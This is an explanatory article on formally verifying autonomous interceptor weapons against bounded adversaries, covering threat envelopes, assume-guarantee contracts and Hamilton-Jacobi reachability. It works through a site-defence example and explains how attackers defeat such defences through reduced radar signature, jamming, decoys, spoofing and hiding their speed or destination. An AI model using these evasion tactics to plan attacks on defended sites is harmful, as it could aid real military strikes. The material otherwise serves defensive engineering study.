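# Worst-case and assume-guarantee verification of autonomous weapons against bounded adversaries

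## What it means to guarantee behaviour against every opponent in an envelope

Worst-case verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves acceptably against every opponent within stated limits. An engineer verifying a weapon or a defence specifies how fast the opponents can move, how hard they can manoeuvre, how many there are, what they know and how they may behave. The set of opponents within those limits is called the envelope. A very simple envelope is "drones that fly no faster than 45 metres per second". A bounded adversary can do anything inside the envelope and is assumed to do nothing outside it. The same mathematics applies to weather and enemies. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a single symbol, the disturbance, for both wind gusts and adversarial agents.

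The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that states have not agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The American definition, from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A drone that picks out incoming aircraft and rams them without anyone confirming each target meets this definition. The definition may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the new text should also cover software that directs other machines to their targets.

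### Testing against an opponent nobody has seen

A developer can test an interceptor against drones that her own side can buy, build or capture, but not against a model that the other side has kept hidden or software that its engineers will load the night before an attack. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016) makes the general point that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, which raises the risk of surprises when their autonomous systems meet. They also have a reason to keep their algorithms secret, because an enemy who can predict a system's behaviour can exploit it.

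Complex weapons produce surprises even when nobody is trying to cause them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. In the second case, according to Scharre, electromagnetic interference had probably produced a false missile track. The operator brought the battery to ready, either unaware or forgetting that it was in an automatic firing mode. The battery fired, and its missile hit a nearby Navy jet. With 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition sorties, there were millions of chances for such a mistake, so even a very low failure rate was enough to cause accidents.

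Random testing gives weaker assurance when an enemy can choose his attack. Suppose a developer flies 1,000 test attackers at her interceptor and it stops them all. If those attackers were random draws from the population it will meet in service, she could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of attackers will get through. But if one flight path in ten thousand beats the interceptor and an enemy finds it, he can fly that path every time, and the 1,000 successful tests put no upper bound on his success rate. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, goes further and says that validating a model only under nominal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave once an adversary is active.

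Running more tests has limited value because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Ten conditions (speed, height, heading, weather, jamming and so on) with five settings each make 9,765,625 combinations. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how exhaustive testing becomes infeasible as the number of factors grows. Testers usually cover only every combination of a small number of factors at a time, but these smaller test suites also become harder to construct as factors are added.

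A better option than random trials is to have a program search for bad cases in simulation. The white paper's example is OpenSBT, an open-source framework that its developers validated on automatic emergency braking with the car-parts maker DENSO. The same kind of search could look for the jamming or spoofing that most disrupts a drone's navigation. Any failure it finds is worth knowing about, but if it finds none, the developer has learned only that this search found no failures within its budget.

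A proof covers every opponent in the envelope at once. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial on one of the main techniques, say formal verification is needed because one must account for all possible behaviours of the system, which most simulation-based approaches cannot do. If a proof covers everything that flies at 45 m/s or less, it also covers a secret drone that obeys that limit, so the verifier needs to know the drone's limits but not its design or software. Tests are still important for checking that the equations in the proof describe the real machine.

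### An interceptor defending a site

A small example makes the definitions concrete, and later sections return to it with the same numbers.

- A single interceptor drone waits at the centre of a site. It flies at 60 m/s and launches 20 s after detection.
- The site's sensors detect attackers at 3,000 m from the centre.
- The interceptor must stop them before they come within 1,000 m of the centre.
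- The assumed attacker speed is at most 45 m/s.
- Both sides can turn instantly, and interception means reaching the same point.

The last line is a simplification, because real drones need room to turn and a real interceptor can miss. The speed limit is one assumption about the enemy, and the detection range is another, less obvious one. Detection at 3,000 m depends on how visible the attacker is as well as on the defender's sensors, so a smaller or quieter drone might be detected later. The section on how wide the envelope can be includes the calculation of whether the defence holds at 45 m/s and at what speed it fails.

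### The claim as a quantified sentence

In its shortest form a worst-case guarantee reads: for every opponent strategy in the envelope, the system satisfies the property. Written out with the defender's part included, it is

Guaranteeing φ from x against every opponent in an envelope E means that the defender has a single policy π such that an encounter starting at x satisfies φ whichever policy δ in E the opponent uses.

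Here x is the starting state (where everyone is and how fast they are moving), π is the defender's decision rule, E is the envelope, δ is one opponent strategy from it and φ is the property. A strategy may react to what the defender does, so it need not be a fixed flight path. Bansal and colleagues let the opponent respond to the defender's choice at every instant, but not respond differently to two courses of action until they diverge. The opponent therefore knows the current state and the defender's current choice, but not the defender's later choices.

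The order of the symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every") matters. As written, one rule has to work against all opponents. Swapping the symbols gives a much weaker statement, that for every opponent there is some rule that beats him. For example, a guard who can block only one of two doors must know which one a thief will use to be sure of stopping him. The defender of a site does not learn the attacker's plan in advance, so she needs one rule that works against all opponents. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses this order to define its robust safe set, requiring that from each state in the set there is a policy that avoids failure under every admissible disturbance.

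For the interceptor, the theorem is that there is a steering rule with which it always reaches the attacker before he comes within 1,000 m of the centre, whatever he does at 45 m/s or less. A single attacker strategy that obeys the speed limit and gets through would refute the theorem. If an attacker got through at 50 m/s and hit the site, the theorem would still be true.

The largest question the guarantee leaves open is whether the real opponent belongs to the envelope E. The proof cannot settle this, because the analyst supplies E at the start. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* points out the same limit in adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains a controller against a simulated opponent. In that approach, a program learns the disturbance policy, but the admissible uncertainty "itself is prescribed".

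The claim has other, less visible gaps. It holds only from certain starting states and often only up to a certain time; *MADR* (2025), a paper on computing such games, defines safety over a finite horizon. The claim gives no probabilities. It covers only φ, while the Department of Defense's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, coding errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. An analyst who wants the proof to cover decoys has to put them into the model. The interceptor example has no decoys, and it assumes that the sensors never lose an attacker once they have found it.

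Assumptions of this kind accumulate quickly. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveyed research on cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls physical parts, and extracted 423 distinct assumptions and 321 guarantees. Some of the assumptions were physical, while others concerned the modelling or the estimates that a controller receives. According to the survey, a guarantee holds in a particular deployment if all the assumptions it requires hold there. For the interceptor, a correct speed limit is not enough to secure the guarantee if the launch takes 30 s.

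### Properties and contracts

The property φ usually takes one of two forms. A safety property requires that the system never enter a failure set, which is a set of forbidden states. An example is "No attacker is ever inside the 1,000 m circle." A reach-avoid property also requires the system to achieve something. In the version that *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) sets out, the system must reach a target set by a deadline and stay out of an unsafe set until then. Such a property might be "The interceptor meets the attacker within two minutes, and before he crosses the circle." If the attacker turns for home before reaching the circle and the interceptor does not meet him by the deadline, the safety property holds but the reach-avoid property fails. That failure matters only if the commander wants the drone destroyed as well as the site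 protected.

Engineers often combine the assumption A and the property G into an assume-guarantee contract, (A, G). Under the usual definition, given in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a valid environment satisfies A and a valid implementation satisfies "A implies G". For the site, A is "attackers appear at 3,000 m and fly at 45 m/s or less" and G is "the interceptor reaches each of them before the circle".

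The word "implies" has its logical meaning here, so a system breaks the contract only when A holds and G fails, and any behaviour satisfies the contract when A fails. An attacker at 50 m/s violates A, so an interceptor satisfies the contract whether it chases him or stays in its box. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) makes this explicit by rewriting each contract in a "saturated" form, which adds to G every behaviour outside A. Contracts can also split a large proof among components, which a separate section covers.

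*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* objects that researchers commonly treat the assumptions in assume-guarantee contracts as formally provable statements, when they are really the interface to an informal world. This objection is especially strong for weapons, because an engineer can prove that a radar component delivers what a guidance component assumes but can't prove what a foreign air force will buy next year.

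### Sound, conservative, vacuous

An analysis is sound if it never calls a state safe when an opponent in the envelope could turn it into a failure. If a sound analysis clears the site for attackers who appear at 3,000 m, then in the model no attacker in the envelope can get through from there. A sound analysis can still be conservative, meaning that it allows for opponents or errors that do not occur and so rejects situations the system could handle. For example, a site planner might reject a cheap sensor because an attacker with perfect sight of the interceptor could get past, even though the real attackers cannot see the interceptor at all.

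The standard method has some built-in conservatism, which *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) traces to the opponent's instantaneous informational advantage. Bansal and colleagues describe the same advantage, explaining that a disturbance such as wind does not really react to the controller, but the analysis has to allow for whichever possible disturbance is worst for the chosen control. The assumption that the opponent reacts is much closer to literally true of a human or machine that watches the interceptor and responds to its moves, so it may be more realistic in war than in civil robotics.

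An analysis that labels every state unsafe is sound, because it never wrongly calls a state safe, but it is useless. A contract has the corresponding flaw when its guarantee is vacuous, meaning that it is true only because its assumption never holds or because it covers no useful situation. "If every attacker broadcasts his flight plan, the site is safe" is vacuous because attackers don't all broadcast their flight plans. A guarantee that holds only for attackers detected at 100 km is vacuous at a site whose sensors see 3 km, because it covers none of the attackers that site can detect.

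*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a contract whose guarantee permits every possible behaviour as valid but pointless. The tempting equivalent for weapons is a system that never fires and therefore never hits the wrong target. The Department of Defense's glossary excludes this approach by defining the minimisation of failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not as never engaging targets.

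### What happens when the envelope grows

Widening the envelope never adds to the situations that the guarantee covers, and it usually removes some. This is a problem when the opponent's capabilities are secret, because the natural response is to assume he is more capable, for example by raising a bound of 45 m/s that might be too low to 60 or 100 m/s.

The proof is short. Call S(E) the safe set for envelope E: all the starting states from which some defender's rule satisfies the property against every opponent in E. Let E₂ be a wider envelope that contains everything in E₁ and perhaps more. Take any state in S(E₂). Some rule works from there against every opponent in E₂. The opponents in E₁ are all among them, so the same rule works against E₁, and the state belongs to S(E₁) as well. Hence

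E₁ ⊆ E₂ implies S(E₂) ⊆ S(E₁).

The comparison makes sense only if the defender's equipment and the property stay the same, since a faster interceptor can offset a faster attacker. The result also concerns the exact sets, so computed approximations can violate it, and such a violation is a sign of numerical error.

Raising the attacker's speed limit at the site from 45 to 50 m/s may make the defence fail from some detection distances at which it succeeded before, but cannot make it succeed from any at which it failed. With no speed limit, an attacker could cross the 2,000 m between detection and the circle before the interceptor left the ground, and no steering rule would help. The same relation between contracts is called refinement. One contract refines another if it accepts every environment the other accepts and permits no behaviour the other forbids. A system that meets the more demanding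 contract therefore also meets the easier one, but the converse need not hold.

A narrow envelope has the opposite problem, because real conditions may fall outside it. Scharre's account of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant gives an example that involves no enemy. The plant had 30-foot flood walls, but the 2011 tsunami topped 40 feet and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. Engineers had prepared the plant to cope with an earthquake, flooding or loss of grid power alone, but not with one earthquake that brought all of them together. An envelope can therefore set its limits too tightly or leave out combinations of conditions, and the second mistake is easy to overlook when the limits are listed separately. Weapon designers also face enemies who may deliberately look for conditions outside the envelope.

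Widening the envelope makes it more likely to include the real opponent, but weakens the guarantee that can be made about the system's behaviour against him. How much weaker the guarantee becomes depends on the system. For some systems, a broad range of envelopes may be wide enough to be credible and still allow a useful guarantee.

The engineer first states the envelope and gives a reason for each limit. She then computes the states from which the guarantee holds, exactly if the problem is small and approximately otherwise. Next, she pushes the limits outward until no useful guarantee remains, and checks what an opponent gains by going just beyond them. Before anyone fields the weapon, officials and lawyers have to certify it, so somebody must vouch for the engineer's assumptions about an enemy she has never seen. Once the system is in use, a monitor has to watch for attackers who break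 those assumptions, with a verified fallback ready.

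## Stating the envelope: physical limits and behavioural assumptions

An engineer writes an envelope by listing everything the opponent controls, setting a limit on each item and recording the basis for that limit. An attacker in the air controls at least five things: how his aircraft move, how many he sends, when they arrive, what they emit (radio, radar, jamming) and how they appear to the defender's sensors. Leaving an item off the list also limits it, because a model with no variable for jamming covers only attacks without jamming.

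Filling in the list for the interceptor that defends a site turns up several limits that its description left unstated.

| What the attacker controls | Limit in the example | What the limit rests on | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 45 m/s | Performance of known drones | A stronger motor, a dive, a tailwind |
| Turning | None: he can turn instantly | No evidence needed | Nothing |
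| Number | One at a time (unstated) | Behaviour | A second drone |
| Timing | Any moment when the interceptor is waiting at the centre | Behaviour | An attack while the interceptor is away |
| Emissions | No jamming (unstated) | Known equipment and behaviour | A jammer |
| Appearance | Visible at 3,000 m, never lost afterwards, no decoys | Known equipment | A smaller drone, a decoy |

The assumption that the opponent's drone can turn instantly needs no evidence, because no real drone can turn faster. A generous limit like this is the best choice whenever the guarantee still holds under it. The limits on speed and detection range have to be tighter, so the engineer needs to know whether the opponent can exceed them, what resources that would take and how soon it could happen.

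### What a limit can rest on

The firmest ground is physical law. When air resistance is the main thing a drone's motor has to overcome, level flight at speed v takes a power of

P = ½ρC_D A v³,

where ρ is the density of the air, C_D the drag coefficient and A the frontal area. No opponent can break this relation. For the same airframe, going from 45 to 50 m/s takes 1.37 times the power, and going from 45 to 60 m/s takes 2.37 times. But an opponent can change most of the quantities in the formula by fitting a bigger motor or a slimmer body. The formula also describes level flight in still air. A drone that starts at 45 m/s and dives 100 m can reach up to 63 m/s if drag is small, and a tailwind of 10 m/s adds 10 m/s over the ground without any extra power. An engineer who derived the attacker's ground speed from his motor alone would get it wrong on a windy day.

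Some physical limits do not depend on any design quantity. A radio signal takes at least 10 microseconds to travel 3 km, so a remote pilot at that distance cannot react sooner. This limit will always hold for every opponent, but it hardly narrows the envelope because the pilot and electronics take far longer to respond.

Most useful limits come from the estimated performance of known equipment. An analyst measures a captured drone, or watches one fly, and takes its top speed as the bound. The bound holds until the opponent modifies the drone or buys a different one. Fitting a new motor may take days, but developing a new jet takes years, and outsiders can often follow its progress. For example, *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the Turkish manufacturer Baykar unveiled its Kizilelma combat drone in 2021 and announced the first three deliveries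 to Turkish forces in November 2026. Outsiders may still not learn the performance figures. *A century of anti-G straining maneuvers*, a medical review, notes that the maximum capabilities of the next generation of fighters remain confidential.

Behavioural assumptions are the weakest basis for an envelope. They cover doctrine, rationality, intent and obedience to rules, and an opponent can usually change any of these easily and without warning, through an order or a software update. Civil robotics still relies on such assumptions. Leung (2024), in the university course *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy*, contrasts methods that guard against everything another driver could do with methods that guard against a few behaviours, such as hard braking. She warns that overly conservative assumptions lead to impractical safety concepts, and that stakeholders differ on which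 assumptions are reasonable. The traffic code and drivers' wish to survive give some support for assuming a narrower range of behaviour on the road. An attack drone has no self-preservation motive to restrain it, and its owner gains by doing whatever the defender has assumed won't happen.

A behavioural limit is more reliable if exceeding it would harm the opponent. In the late-1990s essay *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, Bookstaber argues that the mere presence of missiles that home on radio sources can discourage an enemy from switching on high-power jammers, even briefly. An engineer could use this to justify assuming a limit on enemy jamming, but only for jammers the enemy would mind losing, which excludes a cheap one on an expendable drone.

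### A turning limit belongs to a design

An aircraft flying at speed v with lateral acceleration a turns in a circle of radius

r = v²/a.

An aircraft turning at 250 m/s and 9 g (88.3 m/s²) has a turn radius of about 710 m. At 20 g (196 m/s²), the radius is about 320 m. After two seconds of turning, the 9 g aircraft is about 170 m to the side of its original line and the 20 g aircraft about 320 m, so a defender who planned for 9 g would misjudge the aircraft's sideways position by up to 150 m.

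*A century of anti-G straining maneuvers* puts the operational maximum of the next generation of military jets at about 9 g, because of the pilot's limits rather than the airplane's. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* reports that without countermeasures many people cannot keep enough blood flowing to the brain above about 4 to 5 g. To reach 9 g, pilots need pressure suits and training in straining manoeuvres, in which they tense their muscles and hold their breath.

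Without a pilot, another part of the aircraft sets the limit. Bookstaber wrote that the next constraint appeared to be the engine, because ordinary turbines go out of round and fail above 20 g, while designers could readily build airframes to withstand 20 g in either direction. The relation r = v²/a still holds, but the value of a has more than doubled. The 20 g limit is specific to ordinary turbines, so it does not apply to a small drone with an electric motor.

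Baykar designed the Kizilelma drone for fighter missions, including air-to-air combat, so a defender can no longer assume that an aircraft that flies like a fighter has a pilot on board. Such a drone may turn harder than 9 g, or less hard if its builders saved weight on the structure. The analyst needs evidence about its wings, structure and engine, because its turns are not limited by what a human body can tolerate.

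Limits on speed and turning also have to fit together. An aircraft can tighten a turn by slowing down, but lift grows with the square of speed, so below a certain speed the wings can no longer produce 9 g. From there on, ignoring gravity, the tightest radius settles at

r_min = 2m/(ρSC_L),

where m is the aircraft's mass, S its wing area and C_L its highest lift coefficient. Speed has dropped out of the formula. An envelope that separately allows any speed up to 250 m/s and any lateral acceleration up to 9 g includes a jet turning in a 28 m circle at 50 m/s, which its wings could not do. The analysis stays sound, but it is more conservative than it needs to be. Writing the acceleration limit as a function of speed removes these impossible opponents without any assumption about intent.

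### What each side can observe

The envelope also has to state what the opponent knows. An attacker who sees the interceptor commit to the left can turn right, whereas one whose equally agile drone follows a route loaded before take-off cannot. Leung's course calls the first attacker's policy closed-loop, or reactive, and the second's open-loop, or non-reactive. It also describes leader-follower games, in which one player, the follower, acts after observing the other's move. The usual worst-case analysis treats the opponent as the follower.

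An engineer does better to accept a more conservative analysis and assume from the start that the attackers can see the interceptor, even if every drone of theirs she has examined lacked the sensors to do so. Assuming that they can't see it would shrink the envelope, but they could cheaply invalidate that assumption by adding a small camera.

The defender's knowledge of the state is a harder problem. A proof is about the true state x, but the controller acts on an estimate of x from its sensors, and an opponent can attack that estimate. Bookstaber lists the countermeasures available to a combat drone as signature reduction, jammers, deceivers, expendables and tactics. All but tactics work by changing what the defender's sensors receive, so a model that bounds only motion omits them.

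For the site with the interceptor, each of them gets an attacker past the assumptions while he flies at a lawful 45 m/s:

- **A smaller radar signature.** The range at which a radar detects a target varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, which measures how large it looks to the radar. If the sensors are radars, halving the cross-section cuts the detection range from 3,000 m to about 2,520 m, and cutting it to a sixteenth brings the range down to 1,500 m.
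- **Jamming.** If interference hides the attacker for 10 s, he comes 450 m closer, and the sensors first detect him at 2,550 m.
- **A decoy.** The only interceptor chases an empty airframe while the real attacker approaches from the other side.
- **Spoofing.** False signals shift the attacker's apparent position, and the interceptor follows a correct steering rule to the wrong place.

Engineers usually model sensing errors as bounded noise. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for a self-driving car. Each observation contains an error from a fixed set, and the analysis assumes the worst error along with the worst action by the other party. This suits a sensor that nobody is interfering with and whose accuracy the engineer has measured. Against a spoofer, the size of the error depends on the spoofer's equipment, so the noise bound becomes another assumption about the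 enemy. Bounded noise can't represent decoys, because an error of up to 20 m in one aircraft's position doesn't create a second aircraft. The engineer has to add decoys to the model as extra objects and limit their number.

Signal propagation puts some limits on radar deception. A device that records a radar pulse and returns it late creates a false echo further away than itself, and a delay of 10 microseconds adds 1,500 m. It cannot return a pulse before receiving it, so to fake a nearer target it has to predict the next pulse. A radar that varies its pulses unpredictably makes that much harder. Jamming has a similar limit. Bookstaber points out that when a transmitter spreads its signal over a wider band, the jammer needs proportionally more power to have the same effect, so a bound on jamming can be based on how much power an enemy aircraft could carry. As with turning, a fixed physical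 law sets a limit whose value depends on the design.

### Narrowing the envelope by inferring intent

A robot that guards against everything a person could physically do may be unable to move near people at all. Roboticists have therefore looked for ways to shrink the envelope during an encounter by working out what the other party is trying to do. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, flew a small quadcopter through a room in which a person was walking. Their software assumes that the person is heading for a known goal and prefers steps that help her get there:

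P(u | x; β) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′)).

Here u is a possible step, Q measures how good the step is for reaching the goal from position x, and the sum runs over all available steps u′. The coefficient β sets how strongly the person favours good steps. If she has two options whose Q values differ by 1, β = 0 makes them equally likely, β = 1 gives the better one a probability of 73%, and β = 5 gives it 99%.

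Researchers traditionally read β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treated it as the confidence the robot should have in its model of her. After each observed step, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of about ten values of β. If the person walks around a spill that isn't in the robot's model, her steps look like an inefficient route to the goal. Low values of β then become more probable, the predicted positions spread out, and the robot plans more cautiously. The planner accepted a 1% chance of collision, and the model assumed that the person does not react to the robot.

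Several groups developed the idea further. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) takes the worst case over all actions that are sufficiently probable under the model, which makes the prediction less sensitive to the exact probabilities. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, compute the person's possible future positions in advance for every level of confidence, so the robot only has to look up the right set as its confidence changes. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, infer the goal and β together for several people at once. Their method runs on a graphics processor, which makes it 300 times faster than equivalent methods on an ordinary processor, and it produces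 predictions 125 times a second.

These methods cope well with someone who is merely unpredictable, because odd behaviour lowers the robot's confidence and widens its predictions. But an enemy can exploit this by behaving exactly as the model predicts until the last moment. Each step raises the robot's confidence and narrows its predictions, and the enemy then makes a move with a low predicted probability.

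### Opponents who deceive the inference

Hu, Zhang and colleagues wrote deception into the game itself. Their car does not know whether a person crossing the road is a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 m/s, or a Segway rider, who moves at up to 8 m/s. It keeps a probability b(θ) for each type θ, and it guards against the set of actions

Û = the union of U_θ over all types θ with b(θ) ≥ ε,

where U_θ contains the actions open to type θ and ε is a threshold, such as 20%. If the probability of a Segway falls below 20%, the car stops guarding against actions that only a Segway rider could take. It starts again as soon as the probability recovers. The opponent may do his worst within the current set, including acting so as to confuse the car. The guarantee then depends on what the researchers call the inference hypothesis, which is that the opponent never takes an action that belongs only to types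 the car has set aside.

In 1,000 simulated crossings that satisfied the hypothesis, the car that inferred the person's type had no failures and took 4.7 s on average. A car that guarded against both types throughout also had no failures but took 6.3 s. In further trials, the person could take actions from types to which the car assigned a probability as low as 5%. The inferring car failed in 3.3% of these trials, while the fully cautious car still had no failures. Inference therefore saved about 1.6 s per crossing but made the car's safety depend on an assumption about the person's behaviour.

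In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) tested a larger version of the crossing against an opponent trained to cause collisions. The opponent learned to keep the car's probabilities close to even, so that the car could not identify the opponent's type in time. The inference failed in 475 of 20,000 trials, and 338 of those 475 (71%) ended in a safety failure. In the other 19,525 trials, the safety failure rate was about 0.5%.

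There is also evidence in favour of inference. In a separate set of 1,000 trials against an adversarial opponent, Hu's car stayed safe 94.3% of the time and finished the task 99.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% and 37.6% for a car that did no inference. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reports that the same approach reduced unnecessary caution in scenarios from a large set of real driving data. But the car without inference used a neural network to approximate the worst-case solution, so it lacked the guarantee of the exactly computed controller that never failed in the 2023 experiment. Its poor result is a warning about approximation, but it is little evidence against worst-case reasoning itself.

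Hu also showed how to certify the inferring car. A classifier predicts the starting conditions in which the inference will work, and the car relies on the inference only when an encounter begins in one of them. This raised the certified safety level from 97.3% to 99.2%, although wrong inference was still involved in 101 of the 107 remaining failures. As Hu states, the certificate applies only to encounters with one fixed opponent policy. It therefore does not cover every strategy in the envelope, or an enemy who deceives in some other way.

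An attacker can use the same trick with an aircraft's speed. Suppose the software at the defended site allows for two models of drone, with top speeds of 30 and 45 m/s, and rules out the faster one once an attacking drone has held 30 m/s for a kilometre. An attacker with the faster model can fly it at 30 m/s for that kilometre and then accelerate. This delays him by 11 s, but his drone can then exceed the narrowed envelope while staying within the original one.

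Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information*, analysed this kind of deception for two attackers and one faster defender. The defender measures the attackers' current speeds perfectly but knows only a lower bound on each one's top speed. Which attacker it should chase first depends on those top speeds, so both attackers hide them by flying at the known lower bound. From some starting positions, the defender then has to guess. A wrong guess reduces its captures from two to one, or from one to none, and a right guess gains it nothing extra. The attackers run no risk, because they switch to full speed before flying slowly could worsen their outcome.

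The defender has to guess because she has no useful upper limit on the attackers' speeds, which can be anything up to her own. If she had a well-founded limit low enough to guarantee both captures, she could follow the rule for that limit without guessing.

Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, studied a fast pursuer with a limited turning circle and a slower, more agile evader that can hide its top speed by starting slowly and speeding up later. They proved that the slow start gains the evader nothing from some starting positions, and found numerically that it delays capture from others. Such a delay could be enough for an attacker a few seconds from its target to reach it.

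An attacker can also hide his destination. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) describes a game in which a defender tries to infer which target an attacker is heading for and places her defences accordingly. At equilibrium, the attacker chooses at random between the shortest path to his real target and a path that first approaches a false one. This is his best reply even though the defender's strategy already allows for deception.

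A designer can still use inferred intent in a weapon if a wrong inference can only make the weapon less efficient. For the interceptor, she would compute the safe set for every attacker who flies at 45 m/s or less, and use the software's guess about his model or destination only to choose among steering commands that keep the encounter inside that set. If the attacker has misled the software, the interceptor takes a longer route, but the guarantee still holds.

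## Computing the safe set against a manoeuvring opponent

Once an engineer has written down the envelope, she can compute the safe set, the states from which the defender can always avoid failure. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this by working backwards from failure. The engineer marks the failure states, adds the states from which the opponent can force the system into the marked region within a fraction of a second, and repeats this step until the region stops growing or she reaches her time limit. The final region is the backward reachable set, and every state outside it is safe.

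The method grew out of the question of how to steer a missile chasing an aircraft. In 1948 the mathematician Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation then working largely on military problems for the US Air Force. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, an online biography, early discussions there went through one steering rule after another, but each failed against some manoeuvre. Isaacs realised that finding the best rule also required asking "what optimal evasive scheme for the aircraft?", which made the problem one of game theory.

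Isaacs's first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), includes a problem in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty car park. His colleagues soon lost their enthusiasm and told him that the work was too hard or not rigorous, and a mathematical journal rejected the report. As *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* notes, he published the theory only in internal RAND papers until 1965, when his book *Differential Games* appeared.

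### State, controls and margin

The engineer begins with an equation of motion,

dx/dt = f(x, u, d).

The state x is a list of numbers that describes the situation, such as positions, headings and speeds. The defender chooses the control u within the limits of its equipment, and the opponent chooses the control d within the envelope. The function f gives the rate at which the state changes.

She also needs a function l(x), the signed distance from the state to the failure set. It is positive outside the failure set, zero on its edge and negative inside. For the site with the interceptor, l could be the attacker's distance from the centre minus 1,000 m.

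The value function V(x, t) is the smallest margin l that occurs between time t and the end of the analysis at time T if both sides play as well as they can from state x. The defender tries to maximise this margin, and the opponent tries to minimise it. V replaces the yes-or-no question of whether there will be a collision with the numerical question of how close the system will come to one, which is much easier to handle with calculus. Bansal and colleagues call this turning a game of kind into a game of degree.

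### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

The value function satisfies

min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Its parts have the following meanings.

- **V(x, T) = l(x).** At time T no future remains, so the smallest margin still to come is the present one.
- **l(x) − V.** This is never negative. The present is one of the moments that V covers, so V cannot exceed the present margin.
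- **∇V·f.** The gradient ∇V describes how V changes when the state shifts slightly, so ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes because the vehicles are moving. The defender picks u to raise this rate and the opponent picks d to lower it.
- **∂V/∂t.** This is the rate at which V changes because less time remains.
- **min{ … } = 0.** Neither expression in the braces is negative, and at least one is zero. If the closest approach lies in the future, V is less than l and the other expression has to be zero, so V stays constant along the path that best play produces. If the closest approach is happening now, V equals l and the outlook may improve.

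Without the expression l(x) − V, the equation would account only for the margin at time T. A vehicle could then pass through the failure set, leave it before time T and count as safe. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) uses a slightly different form of the equation that also prevents this error. Its proof gives the opponent an extra control that can freeze the motion, so after forcing a collision he can hold the vehicles there until time T.

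The solution gives both the safe set and a controller. The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero. The controller picks the u that achieves the maximum in the equation, which moves the state in the direction that improves the worst margin fastest. The defender needs this control only at the edge of the safe set and can steer freely further inside, so V can also determine when to switch to a fallback controller.

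V often has creases. If an attacker is dead ahead, turning left may be as good as turning right, and ∇V does not exist on the line where the two options tie. The equation then has no ordinary solution, which is part of why Isaacs's colleagues found his work lacking in rigour. Mathematicians later developed viscosity solutions, which define what it means for a function with creases to solve such an equation. *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2013) credits viscosity solutions with helping to resolve several of the theory's difficulties.

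An engineer can adapt the equation to other properties. If the interceptor must reach the attacker as well as protect the circle, the equation gains a term for the distance to the target. Some limits can be broken briefly. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, add a variable that tracks the time spent outside a lower-priority limit, and guarantee that the total stays within a budget. For example, a commander might accept an attacker inside an outer warning ring for up to 10 s, but never inside the 1,000 m circle. With a budget of zero, the method gives the same answer as the ordinary method.

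### Two vehicles closing in a line

Some cases are simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose two vehicles are closing along a straight line at 100 m/s. Ours can reduce the closing speed by up to 30 m/s every second, and the opponent can add up to B m/s every second. The state has two variables, the gap r and the closing speed v, and the equations of motion are

dr/dt = −v and dv/dt = d − u, with 0 ≤ u ≤ 30 and 0 ≤ d ≤ B.

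Failure means that the gap falls below zero, so l is simply r. Our best choice is to brake fully and the opponent's is to accelerate fully, so the closing speed falls by 30 − B every second. Bringing it to zero takes a distance of

v²/(2(30 − B)).

| Opponent's limit B (m/s²) | Time until the closing speed is zero | Distance needed from 100 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 s | 167 m |
| 10 | 5 s | 250 m |
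| 20 | 10 s | 500 m |
| 25 | 20 s | 1,000 m |
| 29 | 100 s | 5,000 m |
| 30 | Never | No finite distance is enough |

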